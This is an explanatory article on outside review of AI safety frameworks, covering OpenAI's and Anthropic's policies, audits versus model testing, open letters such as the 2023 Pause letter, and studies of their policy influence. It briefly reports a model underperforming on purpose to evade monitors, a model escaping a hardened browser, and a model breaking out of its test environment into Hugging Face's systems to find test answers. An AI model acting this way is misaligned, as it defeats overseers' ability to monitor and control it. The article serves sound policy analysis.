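# Independent expert review and revision of AI safety protocols

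## What AI safety protocols are and what outside review means

An AI safety protocol is a developer's written procedure for assessing and limiting the dangers of its AI systems. The best-known protocols are the safety frameworks that companies publish. A framework applies to the whole company, covers only severe risks, and sets out how capable a model must be to count as dangerous and which safeguards each level of danger triggers. The companies that write these frameworks, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are mostly frontier developers, meaning that they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws that use the term "frontier developer" add their own thresholds of computing power and revenue.

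Outside review is any examination of a protocol, or of the evidence behind it, by people who do not work for the developer. The term covers everything from a critical blog post to a legally required audit, and people who call for outside review do not always mean the same thing.

### A safety framework in use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because the company had to apply its strictest level for the first time in the summer of 2026. The framework deals with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing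 risk of severe harm, and Critical when it makes possible a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI uses evaluations to find out whether a model has reached that point. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, or how well a safeguard holds. The company starts with automated evaluations and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed the threshold. It runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since a determined attacker may get around refusals, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in the wrong hands.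 If doubt remains, slower studies can follow, such as laboratory trials or attempts by human experts to get dangerous work out of the model. OpenAI also applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence rather than deciding by the scores alone.

After a High finding in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have protections against misuse in place before release and keep the model under tight security during development. After a Critical finding, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text contains no such standard, but OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level.

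OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision. Outside involvement is optional. The advisory group "may opt" to ask for an independent expert opinion, and third parties test a model if OpenAI thinks the case warrants it and suitable testers are available.

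The hardest case for this procedure was a model called Astra. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements. By September 1 it had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI then built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones, during which the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. In the same post, OpenAI judged the new safeguards sufficient for release, citing among other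 things that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

Astra went on general release two days later with a system card, the developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. System cards can include unwelcome findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarizes Astra's card, reports that the model was better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade oversight, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing.

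Other frameworks are broadly similar in structure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a typical process in which internal teams first assess whether a model crosses a threshold and then whether the safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough. The frameworks differ more in how binding they are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safeguards the company plans to put in place whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry and will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that judges the overall risk from its models together, whereas a system card accompanies one release.

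### Why outsiders want to check

The developer writes the rule, gathers the evidence on whether a model has broken it, and earns money from the release. Astra's case shows how much discretion this gives the developer. The framework called for a halt. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and delayed its largest planned run until August 28, by which time it had put new requirements in place. Whether this was the halt the framework prescribes depends on what "halt" covers and when the new safeguards became a Critical standard, and OpenAI decided both. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework during this period because its models were nearing or reaching the thresholds in it.

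A company may have good reasons for such a rewrite, since rules for dangers that nobody has yet met will need correction when the dangers arrive. But a reader outside the company cannot tell a correction from a convenient loosening. Outsiders also cannot verify changes to the staff who do the work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026; OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

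There is also evidence for the other side. OpenAI did slow down, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A self-written rule was one reason for the slowdown, but the immediate trigger was that a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The episode therefore does not show how well the framework would have worked by itself.

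Developers also argue that they know their systems best. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, and that few organisations can do them rigorously and securely. Yet the Forum also says that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find mistakes in how the developer ran or scored them, which is a reason for outside review even when nobody doubts the developer's motives. Some of the demand for review comes from inside the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists testing and auditing among the principles he wants in legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

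### Four activities that go by the name of review

Testing a model is the most common form of outside review. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception, both do this. A test can show that a model is able to write a working exploit, but not whether the company then did what its safety framework required.

An audit is a structured check of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, ending in a signed finding. When the standard is the developer's own safety framework, the audit is a compliance review. Anthropic has committed to commissioning a compliance review from a third party about once a year. The review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the outcomes were good, so a company with a weak framework could pass such a review every year.

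Only criticism of the protocol's content would expose its weakness. Anyone can offer such criticism uninvited, using only the published text. When OpenAI published its 2025 framework, the watchdog site AI Lab Watch judged it an improvement on the old one but "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, which leaves little to hold the company to.

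The other three activities can take place without the power to approve or block a release. At OpenAI the chief executive holds that power, subject to the board. At Anthropic the chief executive shares it with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, and they need the board's approval only in certain cases. Anthropic writes that third parties would ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate for all frontier developers, but it has not given them that decision for its own models.

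Most outside work so far has been testing. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that outside checks covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. The checks also largely left out companies' internal use of powerful models before release. A statement that independent experts have "reviewed" a model may therefore mean only that they tested it.

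### Whom the reviewer answers to

Internal audit is a standing function within a company that checks its governance, risk management and controls, and reports directly to the board. Banks and listed companies have had it for decades. Reporting to the board is meant to protect the auditors from the managers whose work they examine, and their position inside the company is meant to give them access that few outsiders get. Gomez and colleagues note that a company may contract out the whole function. This is still internal audit, because the auditors serve the company's board. The company need not publish their findings.

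A hired outsider works for a separate organisation, but the developer chooses the reviewer and agrees the terms of the review. Anthropic's policy on reviewers of its Risk Reports bars organisations with a financial stake in the company and individuals with close personal ties to its staff. It also warns against teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a role in appointing Anthropic's directors, must approve the choice. Even a reviewer who meets these rules can work under tight limits. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August 2026 report, relied on a single company document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of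 their conclusions.

Reviewers whom the developer did not choose are independent in that respect, but they do not necessarily have access to non-public information. A government institute or a regulator's appointee may have legal powers, while a site like AI Lab Watch has none and sees only public information. A law that requires an audit, such as Illinois's audit law, may still let the company choose the auditor.

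### From public demand to enforcement

Outside experts can change how a company behaves only if seven steps happen in order. The table lists them.

| Link | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Public demand | Worry about a danger, often after an incident or a warning from experts | A request to companies or governments for a particular kind of check |
| Choice of reviewer | The request, money, a pool of qualified people, rules on conflicts of interest | A named reviewer with terms of engagement |
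| Access | The terms, and the developer's models, documents and staff | The evidence that the reviewer actually saw |
| Judgement | That evidence and a standard to hold it against | A conclusion, with a degree of confidence in it |
| Published finding | The conclusion, less whatever the developer may redact | A text that the public, rivals and officials can read |
| Revision | The finding and the developer's answer to it | A changed protocol, safeguard or release decision, or a refusal to change |
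| Enforcement | A rule or promise, and proof that a developer broke it | A penalty, a blocked release, or no consequence |

The 2023 Pause letter, which called for safety protocols audited and overseen by independent experts, belongs to the first link. Success at one link does not guarantee success at the next, as METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 illustrates. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), sharing a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR partly disagreed with the company's judgement. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

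Publication went less smoothly. METR could freely state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company had warned in an earlier filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and that it based its decision on what it expected of future models. The sequence of events doesn't show whether METR's reviewers influenced that decision.

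Anthropic's policy requires an external review when a Risk Report covers a model past a certain threshold and the public version redacts information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, board or trustees decide whether the redactions remove such information. The policy is voluntary and sets no penalty for violations, so any penalty would have to come from a law or a contract.

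## What the open letters asked for

Public demands for outside review have mostly come in open letters, and the most famous of these took its central idea from OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement from early 2023. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) OpenAI wrote that developers like itself should "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems", and that "at some point" they might also need an independent review before starting to train a new system.

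OpenAI did not say what would mark that point or who would decide it had arrived. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the statement, opens with an imaginary announcement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, usually called the Pause letter. The letter quotes OpenAI's second sentence and responds, "We agree. That point is now." It leaves out OpenAI's firmer sentence about audits before release. The Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not.

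By May 5 the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and several researchers at DeepMind, one of the labs the letter addressed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and other experts, and the remaining signatories first saw it when the Institute asked them to sign. The Institute had to remove some false names that pranksters had added.

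### The audit clause

The Institute wanted labs and independent experts to use the pause to write a set of shared safety protocols, "rigorously audited and overseen by independent outside experts". This went well beyond OpenAI's idea of developers submitting their own systems for review, because the protocols would cover the whole industry and outsiders would help write them.

The experts therefore had two jobs, writing the protocols and auditing them, and the letter does not specify whether different people should do each. Experts who did both would be reviewing their own work. It is also unclear what they would audit. Taken literally, the wording means that they would judge whether the protocols are good enough, but "overseen" suggests that they would also check whether the labs followed them. A compliance review would cover only the second of these tasks.

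The Institute did not say who would choose or pay the experts, whether they would see unreleased models and internal documents, or what would happen if they objected. The only sanction in the letter was a moratorium if labs failed to pause, so it set no penalty for failing an audit.

The letter does set a standard: systems that follow the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In criminal law, where the phrase comes from, it describes how sure a jury must be before it convicts. It does not specify how much danger makes a system unsafe. In a footnote, the Institute defends the phrase by citing the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, under which AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". But that wording limits the amount of risk and does not specify how sure anyone has to be. An auditor could be almost certain that a model has a one in a thousand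 chance of causing a disaster and still be unable to tell from the letter whether the model passes.

### From a clause to a licence

Three weeks after its open letter, the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which added some of the detail the letter lacked. It recommends that governments require accredited third-party auditors to certify a high-risk system before its developer may deploy it. The rule would cover general-purpose models, models trained with large amounts of computing power, and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Auditors would test for dangers such as whether a system could help someone make weapons. To earn a certificate, a developer would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks and disclose any remaining risks "deemed tolerable".

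The Institute modeled this scheme on the European Union's draft AI Act, which already required outside assessment of some systems. It contrasted this with the voluntary American framework, under which a company could accept the risks it created for other people. In the brief, the Institute also said that governments should require a risk assessment for access to large amounts of computing power. The check would then happen before training, the stage the Pause letter was about, but the Institute did not say that an outsider had to do the assessment.

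By the end of May, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, TIME reported. The single-sentence statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It does not call for any kind of review. The Center wanted to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared it.

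The Future of Life Institute supported the statement and added its own demands. Its *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023) proposes audits of a developer's safety and security protocols before any large training run, by analogy with the precautions that biology laboratories must take. The developer would need approval before release, as a drug company does from the US Food and Drug Administration, and would have to provide evidence that the system posed no "undue risk" and that the expected benefits outweighed the harms. Monitoring would continue after release. Of all the texts discussed here, this one gives outside review the most power, although it does not name the body that would grant approval.

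The closest later equivalent is a letter of June 25, 2025 to Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, about the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how makers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice* lists the requests of its more than 40 signatories, among them Russell and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu. They wanted mandatory outside testing of models that pose systemic risk and 100 staff for the Commission's AI safety unit. They also wanted a standing process for updating the Code as risks changed, with emergency amendments for imminent large-scale threats, whereas the Pause letter had treated the writing of protocols as a task for a single pause.

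They complained that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing", as quoted in CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*. According to CADE, most of the obligations would have fallen on five to fifteen companies.

### Requests for access and information

Other letters left the decision to release a model with the company and asked for something that outsiders need before they can review anything.

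In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates, by the count of the Federation of American Scientists, asked AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited research into how their models could go wrong. A researcher who found a flaw could therefore lose the account needed for other work. Only a small group picked by the companies had clear permission for such research.

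Under this proposal, anyone who followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws could be a reviewer, without being appointed. Reviewers would examine models already on the market and have no say over safety protocols or model releases. The proposal asked for far less than the Pause letter but was much more specific, and a company could meet the request by rewriting its terms of service.

Three months later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies described a different obstacle in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that the companies hold information that nobody else has, including about "the adequacy of their protective measures", and have little duty to share it. Confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation kept staff from telling the public. Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI, and six withheld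 their names.

The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, support a culture of open criticism, and not punish staff who go public after other channels have failed. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". Saunders, one of the signatories, argues in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that nobody should have to trust the company to deal with such concerns by itself. The letter does not specify who would choose the independent organisation, or whether it could investigate the concerns it received.

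PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (August 29, 2025) asked for even less, only evidence that reviews already promised had taken place. Signed by 63 British parliamentarians, it accused Google DeepMind of breaking a voluntary commitment made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a safety report. The model card published a month later had no substantive detail about outside testing, and the company would not tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. The parliamentarians asked Google to publish a timetable for future safety reports, to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their work, and to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, even if Google called it "experimental".

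### Letters without a reviewer

Several of the letters with the most prominent signatories do not specify who would check that their terms were met. In September 2025 more than 300 public figures backed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" with robust enforcement. The call does not name who would verify compliance. A month later the Future of Life Institute launched a statement against superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that Steve Bannon also signed. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) reports that the proposed ban would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be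 safe and controllable, and strong public support. Scientific consensus is a kind of outside judgement, but the statement does not specify how to determine whether it exists.

The letter with the most support from inside the industry is *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026. A copy of the first day's list has 1,134 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies and 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). Slightly under half worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

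The signatories gave stronger oversight as one reason for wanting the option to buy time, but didn't say who should do the overseeing. Fortune (2026) called the language careful and "slightly vague". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer thezvi defends the wording because it let people sign without accepting a particular view of the risks. He also quotes a critic, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubted that security measures or oversight would help much once AI systems began improving themselves.

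Five weeks later, state legislators from New York, Illinois and California revived the call for outside involvement. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls on the labs to agree on a pacing framework that is "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties". This comes close to the Pause letter's shared protocols, except that the labs would negotiate the rules and outsiders would only check them. Taken literally, "verifiable" means only that third parties could check.

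The table compares the texts that asked for some form of outside review.

| Text | Who reviews | What they review | When | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Independent outside experts | Shared safety protocols | From the pause onward | Not stated |
| Institute's policy brief, April 2023 | Accredited auditors | The system and the developer's precautions | Before deployment | No deployment |
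| Institute's next steps, May 2023 | Not named | The developer's protocols, then the system | Before large training runs, then before release | No release |
| Safe harbour letter, March 2024 | Any good-faith researcher | Models in use | After release | Disclosure of the flaw |
| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | An independent organisation, the board and regulators | Concerns raised by staff | At any time | Not stated |
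| Letter to von der Leyen, June 2025 | External testers | Models with systemic risk | Not stated | Enforcement by EU staff |
| Legislators' statement, September 2026 | Third parties | A pacing framework agreed by the labs | Not stated | Not stated |

### Objections to the demands

Some readers of the Pause letter thought it neglected the harm AI was already doing. The Future of Life Institute replied that it took discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs seriously, that it had supported laws against such harms, and that work on present and future dangers could go together. That is a fair answer to a charge of indifference, but the letter's audit clause was still too narrow. It was about the design of advanced systems, and the pause did not apply to products already on sale, so a biased credit-scoring system would probably have escaped review. The April brief addressed this by extending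 audits to systems that affect people's rights. Later that year, two dozen experts addressed both "ongoing harms" and "emerging risks" in a paper ahead of the UK's AI safety summit, according to Common Dreams' *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now to Avoid 'Societal-Scale' Damage*.

The safety standard is harder to defend, because no leading developer could have met it if the Pause letter's own description of the technology was right. The Institute wrote that not even the creators of these systems could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them, and it is hard to see how anyone could prove such a system safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Testing gives only limited assurance, since tests can miss dangerous behaviour. The problem still existed in 2026, when OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release even though the model did not refuse every disallowed request. An auditor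 applying the 2023 standard might well have disagreed.

One reply is that courts convict people without absolute certainty, so the standard need not mean zero risk. The Institute's footnote supports this milder reading, as do its later proposals, which use the terms "tolerable" and "undue" risk. Those terms are easier to meet but leave more to the auditor's discretion. Soares's criticism of the 2026 letter suggests a stricter reply. He says experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that a bridge that divided engineers in this way would be closed at once. On this view, nobody should build a system unless it can be shown to be safe. This position is consistent, but it would turn the audit clause into a ban of unknown length, whereas the Institute had presented the letter as "merely a stepping back" from a dangerous race.

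Critics also doubted that anyone could verify a pause. The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" without explaining how, and it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Institute answered that the total computation used in training is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above a set amount. Such runs needed thousands of specialised chips for months, which made them hard to hide. In its April brief, the Institute suggested that governments monitor data centres and require chips that would alert regulators to large unauthorised runs. But governments would have had to build that system first, so a pause that began in March 2023 would have depended heavily on the companies' assurances. The Institute also expected better algorithms to reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given power, in which case a fixed limit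 would catch fewer powerful models over time.

Some also worried that rivals would use a pause to catch up. The Institute answered that six months was too short for that. But six months was the letter's minimum, and the April brief describes a pause that lasts until labs have protocols that make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which could take years. The same worry came up over the 2026 letter. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini asking, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The signatories had asked for an international effort for much the same reason. More than three years after the Institute asked for an immediate, verifiable pause, they also conceded that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

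## How far open letters changed the policy agenda

Defenders of open letters usually credit them with an indirect effect that political scientists call agenda-setting, the process by which governments come to treat an issue as one that needs a decision. Roughly, well-known people would sign a letter, and their names would attract the press. Coverage would worry the public, or make it easier to voice existing worries. Officials would notice and hold hearings and meetings, and eventually someone would make a decision, such as passing a law or requiring companies to accept outside review. A letter can fail at any of these stages. Even when a decision follows, something else may have worried the public and officials at the same time.

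### Why experts signed the Pause letter

Few of the experts who signed the Pause letter seem to have expected a pause. In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, made up of the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

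Most of them wanted attention from developers, regulators or the public. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, told the interviewers, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but signed because its famous names gave it "a potential for public impact". Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics, hoped it would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed the companies had slowed down, but conceded that nobody could know.

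The sample is small, and people who agree to talk about a letter may not be typical of those who signed it. The interviews also took place some weeks after publication, when the labs had clearly not paused, so some signatories may have remembered their hopes as more modest than they were. But these limitations don't easily explain the admissions of disagreement, which mean that an official couldn't read the list of names as an expert endorsement of the audit clause or any other clause.

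### From famous names to public concern

The signatories' names got the letter into the news. The headline of Kahn's Fortune article of March 29, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*, shows which of them interested the press. According to Struckman and Kupiec, the letter got its credibility from the hundreds of researchers whom the Future of Life Institute had approached personally before publication, but journalists almost entirely ignored these researchers' opinions.

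It is less clear that the letter changed what the press covered. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research showing that coverage of generative AI spikes with major breakthroughs and policy debates. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on March 14, so some of the coverage in late March would probably have appeared without the letter.

Bruinsma and colleagues also studied who leads the debate in Sweden. They searched newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 for opinion pieces that mentioned AI, found 318, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of these, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. This fits the idea that experts can lead a debate on which politicians are fairly quiet. But pieces from 2022 onwards emphasised near-term risks, such as misinformation and lost jobs, more than earlier ones did. If the Pause letter had shaped the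 Swedish debate, one would expect more emphasis on long-term dangers, especially as the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, sometimes appears in the Swedish media as an expert. With so few articles, this is only weak evidence against the letter's influence.

Surveys show broad public support for regulating AI, and people who see greater risks in AI are more likely to want restrictions. But a survey taken at one moment can't show where that support came from. People who already worry about AI may seek out worrying news, so coverage and concern could be linked even if the coverage persuaded nobody.

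An experiment can get around this by randomly assigning who reads what. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, ran one in a representative US survey, alongside an analysis of American news coverage. They varied both the content of a message and its source to separate the effect of the argument from that of the person making it, a distinction that matters for open letters that collect famous signatures. Their messages dealt with racial bias, job automation and the social effects of language models, which are closer to the concerns of the Pause letter's critics than to the letter's warnings about losing control.

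Other survey experiments have found that reading about AI's risks or harms changes people's views of the technology and can increase support for regulation. In one, on AI's environmental effects, it made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. If that holds more generally, famous signatories help a letter mainly by getting people to see it, and may do little to persuade them once they have.

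### Whether officials respond

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether public attention to AI spreads to Congress. For each week from 2017 through 2019, he counted public tweets with the hashtag #AI (about 4.9 million in total), tweets about AI by members of Congress (1,477), and New York Times articles (5,773). He used time-series models, which allow for each group's existing trends, to see whether a rise in one group's attention went with a rise in another's.

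When public tweets rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity usually varies, Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI that week, a 22.4% increase over its average of 6.7. An equivalent rise in New York Times coverage was associated with a 13.1% increase in Congress's tweets. When Congress's own tweets rose by one standard deviation, public tweets increased by only 2.4%. In a further model that included all three groups and looked at effects over later weeks, attention also moved from the public to Congress.

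The result was weaker for the kind of message found in the open letters. Schiff sorted the messages by theme, and his ethics category included safety, bias and accountability. Within that category, a rise in public attention went with a 13.1% increase in attention in Congress, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. For messages about innovation and the economy, the increase was 20.2% and was unlikely to be due to chance.

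Yet Congress became more interested in AI ethics. Over the three years, the share of its AI tweets about ethics rose from almost none to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to about 8%. Public attention does not explain this well. One possible explanation is that experts and campaigners reached legislators more directly.

Schiff's data are a limited guide to open letters. People who tweet with the hashtag #AI do not represent the general public, and tweeting takes a legislator very little effort. Schiff also warns that an outside event could have influenced both groups at once. And his data end nearly three years before ChatGPT launched, when far fewer voters had used a chatbot.

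*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports a field experiment in which researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the organisation. The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on further resources, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%.

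These are relative increases. If 10 in 100 offices in a control group responded, a 28% increase would mean about 13. Clicking a link also doesn't show that a legislator would vote for an audit law. But because the emails were assigned at random, the experiment gives much stronger evidence of cause and effect than Schiff's correlations. Legislators engaged as much with an ethical framing as with an economic one, which is some encouragement for campaigners who write about safety. Engagement was higher in states with less experience of AI policy, where an outside expert may have had more to add.

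The two studies are consistent if experts influence legislators mainly by contacting them, and much less by stirring up the public first. An open letter could still help by giving its organisers a reason to contact a legislator's office and prominent names to mention.

### After March 2023

No leading lab paused. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, published six months after the letter, reports that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead", but credits the letter with making it more normal to express deep fears about AI. It also reports that the White House had persuaded companies to make voluntary safety commitments, regulators from Europe to China were hurrying to finish their rules, and the UK was preparing its November summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park.

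A US Senate subcommittee also questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May and heard from Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the Pause letter, in July. At least some signatories could therefore get their views to legislators that summer, although these two were prominent enough that they might have been invited without the letter.

The letter's organiser, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the British process was now the best hope for slowing AI down. He called the White House commitments "not nearly up to the task" and hoped for American legislation in 2024, which Congress did not pass. The letter failed to achieve what it requested, but its signatories got much of the attention they told Struckman and Kupiec they wanted, though this counts as the letter's success only if the letter caused it.

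"Pause Giant AI Experiments" was one of several possible influences on policymakers. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and GPT-4 eight days before the letter's date. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and companies and campaigners had been lobbying over it ever since. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk in May 2023. By the time of the Bletchley summit, officials had read at least two famous letters and had probably tried ChatGPT themselves.

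British policy is the best case for telling these influences apart. On March 29, 2023, as the Pause letter was making headlines, the UK government published a white paper that favoured light regulation to encourage innovation. Seven months later it hosted the Bletchley summit and announced an AI Safety Institute. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, analysed the ideas behind British policy and found that the government changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. Cheung traces the crisis to the release of prominent AI models in late 2022 and early 2023. Ulnicane, in *Governance fix*, likewise starts from the launch of ChatGPT to explain the controversies that led to the summit, the G7's Hiroshima process and the OECD's work on generative AI.

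But many people who tried ChatGPT thought of it as a toy or a way to get homework done, and somebody had to describe it as a danger to humanity before governments could respond to it as one. The white paper still took the lighter approach four months after ChatGPT's launch, so the chatbot alone doesn't seem to have been enough to change policy. However, white papers take months to write, and this one may not have caught up with events. Most likely, the new models created the opening, and the Pause letter and the May statement influenced what governments did with it. The evidence does not show how much each contributed to the change.

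The letter's most specific proposal, shared protocols with independent auditors, had less influence than its general warning. The pledges and the summit both addressed AI safety, but neither produced such protocols.

### The summer of 2026

The same problem returned in 2026, with an accident as an additional cause. During an internal test, OpenAI's models broke out of their restricted environment and into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the test's answers. A week after OpenAI admitted this, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*.

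The order of events matters. The table lists the main ones.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic reveals that its Claude Mythos model can find and exploit long-hidden software flaws |
| June 4 | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI |
| July 13 | Date on the draft of the AI Kill Switch Act |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an AI agent of unknown origin |
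| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
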